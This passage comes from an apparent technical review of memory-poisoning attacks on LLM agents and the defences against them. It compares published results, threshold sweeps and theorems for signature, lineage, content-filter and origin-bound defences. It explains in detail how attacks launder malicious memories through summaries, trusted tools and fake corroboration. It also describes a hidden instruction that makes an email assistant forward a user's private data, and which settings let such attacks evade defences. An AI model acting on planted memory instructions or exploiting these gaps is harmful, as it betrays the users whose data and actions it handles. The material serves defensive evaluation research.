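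Each cell therefore reports one scripted outcome, with 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and does not estimate how often the attack would work against a real agent. Ouyang and Hou repeated the whole matrix 1,000 times and got identical files, which confirms that the harness is deterministic but adds no new attacks to the sample. They rightly report no confidence intervals for these cells, because there is no sampling variation to estimate.

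The matrix is still useful for checking the software. If a programming error made the signature check accept unknown writers, the poisoning cell would change from 0 to 1, and the automated tests that regenerate the matrix would catch the error. Since only the defence changes between rows, any difference between two rows can also be attributed to the defence.

The signature row contains two counterexamples to the idea that valid signatures make a memory safe, and one is enough to refute it. The zeros for MemLineage cannot prove that lineage tracking stops grafting or multi-hop attacks in general. They show that it stops these scripted examples when the labels and influence scores are correct. Ouyang and Hou accept much of this. They call the harness a mechanism-isolation benchmark, describe the poisoning column as a sanity check and report live-model runs separately.

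### What a "-style" version leaves out

The main contribution of AgentPoison is its optimised trigger, but the poisoning test would work with any string, because the script returns the planted entry whenever the request contains the trigger. The zero attack success rate against signatures depends on how the entries arrive. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia pages that feed the agent's knowledge base. If the agent signs pages as it imports them, the poisoned page will have a valid signature and pass the check.

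In the grafting test, the result depends on who signs the entries. Srivastava and He propose a defence against MemoryGraft in which the agent signs a record only after it has completed a task and the environment has confirmed the result. They expect this defence to discard records created by the attacker's code, which would have no signature. In Ouyang and Hou's version, the agent signs the malicious entry, and signatures fail to stop it. The matrix therefore does not show that signatures would fail against the attack Srivastava and He describe, in which the malicious entries are unsigned.

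Ouyang and Hou do not model MINJA. They argue that the grafting test already gives an upper bound for it, because retrieval in that test is certain. This is reasonable for retrieval, but the attacker's position also matters. In MINJA the attacker is a user, and MemLineage classes user prompts as trusted. Records the agent derives from those prompts would have no untrusted ancestor, so by the rules above the gate would allow the action. An operator of a shared agent could avoid this by labelling other users' messages as external. Without that change, the zero in the grafting column doesn't apply to MINJA.

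Assuming that the malicious entry is always retrieved is a cautious way to test a defence that blocks actions, because a defence that stops the attack under that assumption will also stop it when the entry is retrieved only sometimes. The assumption is far too pessimistic for estimating risk, and it can rank defences in the wrong order. Suppose a search would really return the malicious entry in 40% of attempts and the agent always acts on it. Defence A re-ranks the search results and halves the retrieval rate to 20%, while defence B leaves retrieval unchanged and blocks 30% of harmful actions.

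| | Real retrieval | Assumed retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 100% |
| Defence A (re-ranks results) | 20% | 100% |
| Defence B (blocks some actions) | 28% | 70% |

Defence A outperforms B when the test uses real retrieval. A test that assumes retrieval skips the step where A works, so A appears useless and B ranks first.

*MemoryDojo*, by contrast, leaves retrieval to each memory system, and Yang and colleagues also record whether the retrieved content had persisted in memory, propagated, or both. This comes closer to measuring how far content travels than a fully scripted chain does, but it gives the tester much less control over K.

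Tests also often assume that malicious text is stored intact. Many memory systems, however, extract a few facts from a conversation, rewrite them and discard the rest. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft all neglect this step and that earlier attacks therefore fail on realistic systems. They designed their own attack to survive extraction and rewriting, and it reached success rates of up to 95%. They have an interest in finding the older attacks weak, but their argument is consistent with the *MemoryDojo* run in which Graphiti's extracted facts no longer contained the malicious instruction.

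### Legitimate memories already in the store

Poisoning attacks are easier when the memory holds few legitimate entries. When a search returns the k closest entries, a poisoned entry reaches the model only if fewer than k legitimate entries are closer to the request. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested attacks on EHRAgent, a patient-records agent that came with only four stored experiences. Almost every attack they tried did well, so they added 700 more experiences to make the test harder.

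Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on the same agent but went back to four initial records, and the harmless requests mixed in with the attack requests added more. They then varied the number of harmless requests while keeping the number of attack requests fixed, using three victim-substitute pairs for each dataset.

| ASR by number of harmless requests | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (MIMIC-III) | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
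| Patient records (eICU) | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Online shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III differs because its requests are short and have a similar structure for every patient, so a harmless question about another patient can look more like the victim's question than a poisoned record does. They also write that the injection rate stayed above 90% at every density, but they report a rate of 82.2% for MIMIC-III with 100 harmless requests.

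In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) re-examined MINJA with legitimate memories about the victim already in the store. They used a patient-records agent, one victim, one substitute and 50 differently worded attack prompts. In the baseline, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two requests, and the agent retrieved up to three memories. They then added six legitimate memories, two of them about the victim.

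| ASR | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, 3 retrieved | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate memories, 3 retrieved | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate memories, 5 retrieved | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate memories, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27.27% |

Six entries removed most of the attack's success, and retrieving more memories restored much of it. The runs with 5 and 10 retrieved memories also used four attack requests instead of two, but using four made no significant difference when the agent retrieved three memories. Attack success seems to have fallen for different reasons in the two models. For GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100% to 26.67%. For Llama, it stayed at nearly 100%, so the malicious content entered memory but didn't change the answer.

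From these results, Sunil and colleagues conclude that MINJA would be much harder to carry out in a hospital system with millions of records. The direction of the effect is plausible, but much of its size may come from their set-up. They rank memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Every extra sentence in an attack request increases that distance, which favours short legitimate questions. The original MINJA used embeddings, up to 15 attack requests per victim and four or five rounds of shortening, after which no added text remained. Sunil and colleagues used two requests, which leaves little room for shortening, and both examples they print still contain the added instruction.

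Their Llama comparison also changes two things at once, because the experimenters cleared the memory between attacks in the baseline but let it accumulate in the other condition. Rates such as 52.94% and 27.27% cannot come from 50 equally counted trials, so the number of trials behind each rate is unclear.

The shopping results in the original paper are another reason for caution, because the attack barely weakened as the store filled with harmless requests. However, those requests did not mention the victim, while two of the memories in the re-examination did. Together, the experiments suggest that the relevance of the legitimate memories matters more than their number. A test store should therefore contain ordinary entries about the people and tasks the attacker is targeting.

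### Trust scores that no threshold can fix

Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores it only if that score is high enough. At retrieval, the defence lowers the scores of memories gradually as they age. They sent 101 attack requests to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini and repeated the test with Gemini-2.0-Flash. In each test, the same model ran the agent and helped to score its memories.

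With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory defence. All scored 0.4 or lower and the defence rejected every one, so it kept out useful entries as well as poisoned ones. An earlier filter on the agent's inputs and outputs probably stopped many of the other attacks, so the result doesn't show how the memory defence would have handled them.

With Gemini, 151 candidates reached the defence. It rejected 69, which scored 0.35 on average, and accepted 82, which all scored 1.0. Of the accepted entries, 54 were poisoned, so about two thirds of the resulting memory was malicious. The check at retrieval, at its standard threshold of 0.5, would have removed none of these entries. These figures count stored entries and don't measure how many later answers would have been wrong.

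Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a defence needs a carefully calibrated threshold, but their data suggest a more basic problem with the scores. No entry in either run scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so moving the threshold within that range would not have changed any decision about what to store. In the Gemini run, the 28 harmless entries that the defence accepted had exactly the same score as the 54 poisoned ones, so no threshold could have separated them. This happened even though the scoring compared the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which a deployed agent would not have.

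## How do chain length and thresholds change the result?

In the tests by Sunil and colleagues, attack success rose as the agent retrieved more memories. A defence's settings can matter just as much, and a small change to a threshold can take a defence from an attack success rate of 0% to complete failure. Changing how many times the agent rewrites the malicious content can have the same effect, even if the defence stays the same. Researchers study these effects with a sweep, which repeats one test at a series of settings.

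### How an untrusted label travels along a chain

MemLineage, the lineage defence built by Ouyang and Hou, gives a new entry the worst grade among its influential parents, from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Its gate blocks sensitive actions that rely on entries graded 2 or 3. In symbols, the grade of a new entry c is:

g(c) = maximum over all parents p of ( 1[w(p, c) > τ] × g(p) )

Here g is the grade and w(p, c) is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly parent p influenced c. The term 1[w(p, c) > τ] equals 1 if that score exceeds the lineage threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Because the rule takes the maximum, one influential untrusted parent makes the new entry untrusted, even if all its other parents are trusted.

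Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem about this rule called Untrusted-Path Persistence. It applies to a path of entries p₀ → p₁ → … → p_k in which each entry is a parent of the next. If p₀ has grade 2 or higher and every link has w > τ, then p_k also has grade 2 or higher. The proof goes link by link. When an entry has grade 2 or higher and the next link passes the threshold, the maximum that sets the next entry's grade includes that entry's grade, so the next grade is also at least 2.

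The theorem covers only paths on which every link passes. If none of an entry's parents scores above τ, MemLineage falls back to grading the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou argue that the software should not invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, although they note that an operator can reverse this default and accept more false blocks. The fallback matters most on a simple chain, where each entry has a single parent. One weak link is then enough to lose the untrusted label, and the label never comes back, because every later entry descends from one that now counts as trusted. For a chain of K links with scores w₁ to w_K, the exact condition is therefore:

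the untrusted label reaches the last entry if and only if the smallest of w₁, …, w_K is greater than τ

Raising τ weakens the defence, although a high threshold may sound strict. τ is the score that an untrusted parent must exceed to pass on its label, so when τ is higher, more labels disappear and the gate has less to act on. At τ = 1 no label can pass, because no score is higher than 1. Ouyang and Hou confusingly write that τ = 0.30 "blocks the chain" at K = 5, but the threshold actually stops the label, and the attack goes through.

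The software may contain a similar mix-up. When the program fails to connect to the language model that scores influence, it records a low score, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe choice. But under their rule, a low score removes the untrusted label unless the score is above τ.

An attack can also succeed in a single step if the untrusted parent scores below the threshold. With τ = 0.30, Ouyang and Hou tested an entry that had several influential trusted parents and one untrusted parent. The attack failed when the untrusted parent scored 0.50 and succeeded when it scored 0.20. Reversing the default would not have helped, because it applies only when no parent passes the threshold, and the trusted parents passed. Lowering τ to 0 for recorded links stopped the attack.

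### A schedule of falling scores

To see how τ and K interact, Ouyang and Hou replaced the scoring model with a script that returned preset influence scores. They combined seven values of τ, four chain lengths and five sets of scores, for 140 outcomes in total. In the set with the steepest decline, the score of link k is:

w_k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
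| Score | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

Suppose the agent reads the web page about backups and rewrites it five times, and τ is 0.30. The first four links score above 0.30, so entries e₁ to e₄ all inherit grade 3 from the page. The fifth link scores 0.216, so entry e₅ has no parent above the threshold and becomes trusted. The gate then lets the agent send the customer list to the attacker.

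Because the scores fall at every link, the last one is always the lowest. The label therefore survives a chain of length K exactly when

τ < 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

In the next table, "kept" means the untrusted label reaches the last entry, so the gate blocks the attack, and "lost" means the attack gets through. Ouyang and Hou did not test K = 4, so that column comes from the formula.

| τ | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 (calculated) | K = 5 |
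|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 0.10 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 0.30 | kept | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| 0.50 | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| 0.90 | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| 0.99 | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| 1.00 | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Exact limit for τ | below 0.90 | below 0.63 | below 0.441 | below 0.309 | below 0.216 |

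For agents that may rewrite content five times, Ouyang and Hou recommend a τ of 0.10 or lower. Under the formula, any value below 0.216 would work, including 0.20. Their figure is lower because they tested no value between 0.10 and 0.30. A τ of 0.10 is cautious, since under this schedule it would keep the label for up to seven links (the seventh scores 0.106).

They also write that a test with K = 1 would suggest a limit of 0.30, but in their own results the label survives one link at τ = 0.50, and the exact limit is 0.90. Someone who tested only the shortest chain could therefore choose a threshold that is much further off than they suggest. Under this schedule, no τ above 0 is safe for chains of every length, because the scores keep falling towards 0.

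Chain length makes no difference when every link has the same score. In Ouyang and Hou's main comparison of attacks, every entry in the context counts as a parent with a score of 1. With that scoring, the label survives any number of links if τ is below 1, but is lost at the first link if τ equals 1. The comparison used τ = 0, so the multi-hop result would have been zero with five rewritings as well as with one.

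Uniform scores spread the untrusted label too widely. If the agent writes a note about the user's diet while an unrelated web page is in its context, the note becomes untrusted. A model that scores influence is supposed to prevent this, but with τ = 0 even a score of 0.01 passes the label on, which brings back much of the problem. Ouyang and Hou found that stricter values of τ would still have allowed all four of their harmless workflows. That analysis did not use a real scoring model either, so it cannot show how many useful notes such a model would mislabel.

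### What scripted scores leave unmeasured

The sweep shows what the rule does with a given set of scores, but the protection depends on how a real model would score the links. Ouyang and Hou call the key quantity the attribution recall at chain length K, or r_K. For a simple chain, it is the share of K-link chains in which every link scores above τ. They present the sweep as measuring r_K for three ways of scoring influence, but they report results only for uniform and scripted scores, not for the third method, which reads influence from the model's internal attention weights.

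The steady decline in scores is an assumption, which Ouyang and Hou call realistic because a scoring model might become less confident at each step. But each score compares an entry only with its immediate parent, and the fifth summary may resemble the fourth as closely as the first resembled the web page. If so, there would be no reason to expect the scores to fall.

Chain length could still matter because scoring errors can accumulate. If the model scores each link correctly, above τ, with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, the label would survive one link in 95% of cases and five links in 0.95⁵ = 77%. Failures would then increase gradually with chain length instead of appearing all at once at K = 5. Only a test with a real scoring model could show which pattern is closer to the truth.

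### An illustration: when the attack can also fade

In the scripted runs, the malicious payload always survives rewriting. With a real model, each summary might drop the part that the attacker needs, so a longer chain makes both attack and defence harder. The following numbers are illustrative and assume that the payload survives each rewriting with probability 0.8, that the agent always acts on a payload that survives, and that MemLineage receives the falling scores from the table above with τ = 0.30.

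| ASR | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| MemLineage, τ = 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

A tester who used only K = 1 would report that the defence cuts ASR from 80% to 0%, but at K = 5 it has no effect. Averaging over chain lengths would hide most of the problem. With equal numbers of attempts at each length, the overall rate would fall from 54% to 7%, even though every remaining success comes from the chains on which the defence does nothing.

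The undefended success rate falls as K grows, so an attacker facing no defence would prefer a short chain. Against MemLineage, the attacker's best choice is the shortest chain that loses the label. The next table shows the best choice for several thresholds under the same assumptions.

| τ | Shortest chain that loses the label | ASR at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 51% |
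| 0.30 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 17% |

Lowering τ reduces the attack success rate because the attacker needs more rewritings, and each one may destroy the payload. Some attacks still succeed. How much a lower τ helps depends on how likely the payload is to survive each rewriting. If that probability were 0.95, the last row would be 66% instead of 17%.

Little is known about how often real agents produce long chains. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who traced whether the malicious content their agents retrieved in later sessions came from an entry written in the poisoned session, a newer entry that the content had spread to, or both. With attack texts optimised against GPT-5.6-Luna, newer entries appeared in 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious content, depending on the memory system. They appeared without an original entry in only 0.6–17.5% of these sessions.

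This is mildly encouraging for lineage defences. An original entry has fewer links behind it than its descendants, so it is more likely to have kept its untrusted label, and a gate that checks both may still block the action. However, Yang and colleagues did not count the links or optimise the texts to produce long chains. They also left retrieved memories out of the session record that each memory system processed, which removed one way for old content to be rewritten repeatedly. A real agent that summarises everything in its context might produce longer chains.

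### Waiting is different from rewriting

Dormancy is the time between planting an entry and triggering it, usually counted in sessions. It is easy to confuse with chain length (K) because both make an attack look more distant from its source. An agent can rewrite an entry five times in one afternoon, which gives K = 5 with almost no dormancy. It can also leave an entry untouched for 100 sessions, which adds dormancy without changing K.

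Louck tested dormancy by placing 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 sessions between planting the poisoned entry and triggering it. Attacks succeeded in 51–61% of runs without a defence and in 0% with TMA-NM, Louck's origin-bound defence, at every gap length. The zeros follow from the design, because TMA-NM relies on a label attached when the agent stores the entry, and waiting does not change that label. The undefended results are more informative because they show that the attack did not become less effective over eight sessions, though a busy assistant may get through that many in a day or two.

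*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer gaps. The attacker sends an email that makes an email assistant store a hidden instruction. The instruction takes effect only when the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and it makes the assistant forward the user's message to the attacker. An attempt counts as a success only if the forwarded email contains all the personal information in that message. The paper used an automated search to refine the attack for each subject and type of memory, then tested it on cases the search had not used.

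With Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence and 100 harmless sessions in between, the ASR was 80–100%, depending on the type of memory. Das and colleagues saw no systematic decline between 0 and 100 sessions, but their data were too noisy to reveal a moderate one, such as a fall from 90% to 70%. When they shuffled the 100 harmless sessions differently in each of 20 trials, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for a memory that searches chunks of past conversations, and 33 points for one that keeps recent conversations in the context window. Each point on their main curve averages three runs. If those runs are independent and vary as much, the standard error for the first type of memory is about 43 ÷ √3 = 25 points.

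Yang and colleagues did find a decline in four of their five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of sessions, both soon after the planting and more than 30 sessions later. Much of the disagreement between the two studies is probably due to differences in what they measure. Das and colleagues end every test with a request on the subject that activates the attack, while Yang and colleagues count every later session, including many with little connection to the attacker's goal.

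Sessions before the planting also affect the result. Letta's steady rate came from tests that started with an empty memory. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, the share of later sessions in which Letta supplied malicious content fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and none of those sessions led to the attacker's goal. They suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to core memory, which it always shows the model. An attack on Letta may therefore be very durable once it is in core memory, but much less likely to get there if the assistant already has memories of its user.

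In some systems, waiting can also lengthen the chain. Mem0, for example, compares new facts with stored ones and merges or corrects them, so an old entry may change each time the user mentions a related subject. A tester who reports only the number of sessions cannot tell whether the success rate fell because memories competed, because the entry was rewritten, or both. Logging every change to the malicious entry would separate the two effects.

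### No good setting for the content detector

A content filter blocks entries whose maliciousness score exceeds its detector threshold, so a lower threshold is again stricter. Louck uses τ for both this threshold and the lineage threshold, but the two are unrelated.

Louck's sweep used three models. Each acted as both agent and detector, and scored memory entries from 0 to 100. The test contained 27 legitimate actions and 81 attacks that used laundered content. Utility here means the share of legitimate actions that the defence allowed.

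| Detector threshold | Successful attacks (of 81) | ASR | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.7% | 9 | 33.3% |
| 20 | 15 | 18.5% | 23 | 85.2% |
| 50 | 18 | 22.2% | 24 | 88.9% |
| 75 | 21 | 25.9% | 27 | 100% |
| 100 | 45 | 55.6% | 27 | 100% |

The detector reached an ASR of 0% only when it blocked everything. Its lowest ASR at full utility was 25.9%. Between these two settings, relaxing the threshold from 5 to 20 allowed 14 more legitimate actions and 12 more attacks.

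At a threshold of 5, this detector has an ASR below 4% but blocks 18 of 27 legitimate actions. At 75, it blocks no legitimate actions but misses a quarter of attacks. Two research groups could therefore report very different results for the same detector by choosing different thresholds, and a reader who saw only one result would not know that no threshold does well on both measures.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. For 21 successes in 81 attacks, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 36%. Even 27 allowed actions out of 27 is compatible with a true rate of 88%. The results at thresholds of 50 and 75 differ by only three attacks and three legitimate actions, so the sweep gives little reason to prefer either.

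Louck concludes that the weakness is structural and that better tuning cannot remove it. The sweep supports this for the models and texts tested. If an attacker's note and a legitimate note look the same, any score based on their text will be the same for both. It is harder to say how often that happens outside the test, because Louck wrote both the attacks and the legitimate cases. A different detector could also produce better trade-offs, for example if it had more context than these models did. Because a sweep describes only one detector, the wider claim about content-based defences rests on Louck's theoretical argument.

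### When the threshold counts trusted sources

The corroboration threshold k is the number of independent trusted sources that TMA-NM requires before untrusted information may drive a sensitive action without the user's approval. The default is 2. Louck varied k from 1 to 4 for legitimate actions with 1 to 4 confirming sources. An action went ahead automatically if it had at least k confirming sources, and otherwise the user had to approve it.

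These results follow directly from the rule. How much extra work a higher k would create depends on how many trusted sources ordinary actions have. Suppose that out of 100 legitimate actions based on outside information, 20 have one trusted source, 50 have two, 20 have three and 10 have four. The user would have to approve 20 of them with k = 2, 70 with k = 3 and 90 with k = 4. Louck leaves measuring the real distribution to future work.

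The attacks succeeded in 0 of 18 runs at every value of k, including k = 1, which Louck labels insecure. This does not show that k = 1 is safe, because the attacker in this sweep controlled no trusted source and so had nothing to count towards even the lowest threshold. The sweep therefore measured only the burden on the user.

In a separate test with three models, Louck let the attacker take over trusted sources. The test also compared a simple count, which treats every trusted source as a separate vote, with TMA-NM's own method, which counts sources from the same administrative domain only once.

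| Sources the attacker controls | k | ASR, simple count | ASR, one vote per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two, same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Here k does affect the attack success rate, which rises in a single jump once the attacker controls k independent sources. The defence holds until that point, after which the gate offers no protection. The 67% presumably reflects how often the models attempted the action. By the same rule, one compromised source would defeat k = 1, although Louck did not include that case.

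The third row shows that k = 2 can mean two different levels of protection. If two apparently separate services belong to the same provider, an attacker who breaks into that provider gets both votes under a simple count. A paper that reports only "k = 2" therefore omits whether the services share a provider, which changed the result from 0% to 67%. Louck recommends k = 2 for routine, reversible actions, at least 3 for large payments or permission changes, and direct user approval for the most serious actions.

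*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar threshold to a memory that many users share. An entry becomes available without further checks once N different users or agents have endorsed it, and each identity can endorse it only once. The obvious attack is to use fake accounts, so the right N depends on how many identities an attacker can obtain. It also depends on how often honest users endorse a malicious entry by mistake, since each mistake reduces the number of fake accounts needed. A valid rejection freezes the process and sends the entry to a panel. Jiang and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the risk of accepting a poisoned entry falls as the community grows. As with k, an attack success rate for a given N means little unless we know how many identities the tester gave the attacker.

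### How close is a zero to failure?

In the illustrative chain with τ = 0.30, the defended ASR is 0% at both K = 1 and K = 4, but the margins differ. At K = 1 the lowest score is 0.90, which would have to fall by 0.60 before the label disappeared. At K = 4 the lowest score is 0.309, so the attack would get through if the scoring model rated that link just 0.01 lower. A sweep over τ shows the difference, because the ASR at K = 1 stays at 0% until τ reaches 0.90, while the ASR at K = 4 changes just above 0.30.

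A sweep can miss such an edge if its steps are too wide. Ouyang and Hou's values of τ jump from 0.10 to 0.30 and from 0.50 to 0.90, so their results show only that the edge for K = 5 lies somewhere between 0.10 and 0.30. When two neighbouring settings give different outcomes, a few more runs between them will usually locate the edge much more precisely. With a live model, each setting needs repeated runs, because an apparent edge between two single runs may be due to chance.

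In Louck's test of k, the success rate stayed at zero because the attacker could not use the weakness that a low k creates. Before treating a flat rate across a sweep as a sign of robustness, a tester should therefore include at least one attack that is expected to succeed at the weakest setting. For k = 1, that would be an attack by someone who controls one trusted source.

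## Which classes of defence stop which attacks, and why do papers disagree?

No class of defence has stopped every attack in every published test. Signatures keep out entries from unregistered writers, content filters catch openly malicious text, and lineage defences work as long as the link to the untrusted source survives. Origin-bound authority has had an attack success rate of 0% against every attack that respects its assumptions, but only in tests run by its designer. Results for a single class can also differ widely between papers. The attack success rate against lineage defences is 0% in one paper and 47% in another, and the rate against the consensus defence A-MemGuard is 3.8% in one and 100% in another. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks, the way researchers rebuilt each other's defences, and their assumptions about labels.

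### Five classes on one benchmark

Louck compared five classes in scenarios from 12 domains, including finance, healthcare and travel. The attacker always wants a sensitive action, such as a payment, a changed setting or data sent outside. Eight models each made 24 attempts per type of attack, so every defence faced 192 attempts of each type. In the direct attack, the malicious text enters memory undisguised. The other three attacks launder it:

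- Self-summarisation: the agent paraphrases untrusted text into a note of its own.
- Trusted-tool echo: a tool that the agent trusts returns content supplied by the attacker.
- Manufactured corroboration: the attacker plants several untrusted items that agree with each other.

| Defence class | ASR, direct attack | ASR, laundering (mean of three channels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content trust scoring | 0% | 68% |
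| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session information-flow control | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, so none of the zeros comes from blocking everything.

Content trust scoring approves an action if any memory behind it looks harmless, or if at least two memories agree. The direct attack fails because its text looks malicious. Paraphrases and tool outputs look harmless, and an attacker can plant several items to meet the two-memory requirement, so laundering succeeds as often as it does with no defence. A real content filter might do better than this rule, as the language-model detector did in Louck's threshold sweep.

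The information-flow row matches the undefended row because Louck's version of this defence assumes that memory is clean, so it trusts whatever the agent retrieves and approves the action. This reasonably represents a system that discards its labels between sessions, but it isn't a test of the actual CaMeL or Fides software. Treating everything read from memory as untrusted would probably stop most of these attacks, but also a good deal of legitimate work.

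The lineage rule approves an action unless one of the memories behind it has a working link to an untrusted ancestor. The direct attack has such a link, and so do the planted items in manufactured corroboration. Self-summarisation drops the link, and tool echo replaces it with a link to a trusted tool. An appendix gives the undefended rates as 74% for summarising, 68% for tool echo and 61% for corroboration. If lineage stops only the corroboration attacks, its average should be

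(74 + 68 + 0) ÷ 3 = 47%

which is the reported figure. Lineage therefore seems to give full protection on one channel and none on the other two, where attacks succeed about 71% of the time.

TMA-NM, Louck's own system, closes all three channels. Its untrusted label stays on a note when the note is paraphrased, and passes to a tool's output if any of the tool's inputs are untrusted. Planted items never count as trusted confirmation, however many there are. Louck also ran TMA-NM in a longer tool-using loop and on the memory product Mem0. Attacks succeeded in 61.7% of undefended episodes in the loop and 50.0% on Mem0, but in none with TMA-NM.

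### What the theorems prove

Louck argues that these failures follow from the type of signal each class uses. Let D(x) be the trust level that a defence gives to a memory item x, where untrusted ranks lowest, agent next and trusted highest. A defence is malleable if some laundering step τ can raise that level without the consent of a trusted source:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Three theorems follow, for a small formal model of writing, retrieving and acting:

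- T1: if a defence relies on content, or on a lineage link that can be derived from content, some laundered item can trigger a sensitive action.
- T2: an unsafe action is also possible if the system doesn't record origin when it writes an entry.
- T3: no unsafe action is possible if authority depends on origin, and if only k independent trusted sources or the user can raise it.

Louck checked these with TLC, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and k = 2. For T3, TLC found no violation in 3,270 states. It also confirmed that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck extended this result to memories of any size with an argument by hand.

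The theorems depend heavily on what their formal model lets an attacker change. In that model, paraphrasing can alter an entry's text and its lineage link, but never its origin label. Letting the attacker alter the link is realistic if a language model infers it by comparing texts, because the attacker influences those texts. It is less realistic if the software records everything in the agent's context as a parent, since no wording can change that record.

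TMA-NM needs a similar record, because it can't pass on an untrusted label without knowing that the note drew on an untrusted page. Louck accepts that it is difficult to trace which retrieved value an agent used in a deployed system. One of the supporting studies traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The theorems show that a safe defence needs records the attacker cannot influence. A lineage system could keep such records too, and an origin system could fail to if it were poorly built.

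### Four published attacks

Louck also rebuilt four published attacks to run on the same eight models: MemoryGraft, Trojan Hippo, the conversational attack by Wang and colleagues, and MemMorph, which disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tool an agent chooses.

| ASR | No defence | Lineage | LLM-judge detector | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Hippo | 78% | 78% | 44% | 0% |
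| MemoryGraft | 41% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| MemMorph | 27% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Conversational attack | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 38.2% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 0% |

Every successful attack against lineage came from Trojan Hippo, in which a hidden instruction sends the user's private data to the attacker. Louck explains that the lineage rule in this study checks for conflicts with a trusted registry, and the attacker's address doesn't conflict with anything in it. Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage instead blocks any sensitive action that relies on an untrusted ancestor. An instruction from a stranger's email would presumably be labelled untrusted, so MemLineage should stop this attack if the lineage links stay intact. The 78% for Louck's version of lineage may therefore not apply to MemLineage.

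Wang and colleagues reported success rates of up to 95% for the conversational attack, but Louck's rebuilt version succeeded in only 7% of undefended runs. Louck counts only sensitive actions, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a defence achieves little by stopping such a weak version.

### Why lineage scores 0% in one paper and 47% in another

Ouyang and Hou's lineage defence reduced attack success to 0% on all three of their scripted attacks, including one that passes through the agent's own summary. This conflicts with Louck's result, but the two workloads treat summaries differently. In Ouyang and Hou's script, every entry in the agent's context counts as a parent with full influence, so a summary always keeps its link to the web page. Louck's benchmark counts an attack as self-summarisation only if that link is lost. Ouyang and Hou's matrix also has no case in which a trusted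 tool repeats untrusted content.

The defences also differ. Louck wrote a simplified "MemLineage-style" rule instead of running Ouyang and Hou's software, and this rule changes between studies. In the main benchmark, the rule stopped every direct attack. In a second study, which varied the wording of the attacks, it let through 24.4% of the blatant ones because it allowed malicious memories to trigger actions if their source was correctly recorded, which MemLineage's own gate is designed to prevent.

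The last difference is whether to trust an entry when a link is inconclusive. MemLineage trusts it by default, but an operator can reverse this. Louck tried both settings on three models.

| Lineage default | Direct | Self-summarisation | Tool echo | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow if inconclusive | 0% | 78% | 74% | 0% |
| Deny if inconclusive | 0% | 0% | 74% | 0% |

Changing this one setting lowered the average attack success rate over the three laundering channels from 51% to 25%, but the stricter setting also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

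Neither setting stops tool echo, because the link is conclusive and correctly leads to a tool that the system trusts. A system can stop the attack by passing the labels of a tool's inputs on to its output, as TMA-NM does. Louck agrees that a lineage system with such labels would stop the attack, but would classify that system as origin-bound authority. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the boundary between the two classes.

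The two results are compatible. Lineage blocks the attack if the link survives and has no effect otherwise. Ouyang and Hou assumed that the link always survives, while Louck assumed that summarising always removes it. The real success rate depends on how often a working attribution model loses the link, which neither paper measured.

### Why a pooled score depends on the mix of attacks

A pooled attack success rate is a weighted average:

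pooled ASR = sum over attack types of (share of attempts × ASR for that type)

Louck gave the three laundering channels equal shares of the test, which produced 47% for lineage. The same defence would have got 0% on a test made up entirely of manufactured corroboration and 71% on one split evenly between summarising and tool echo.

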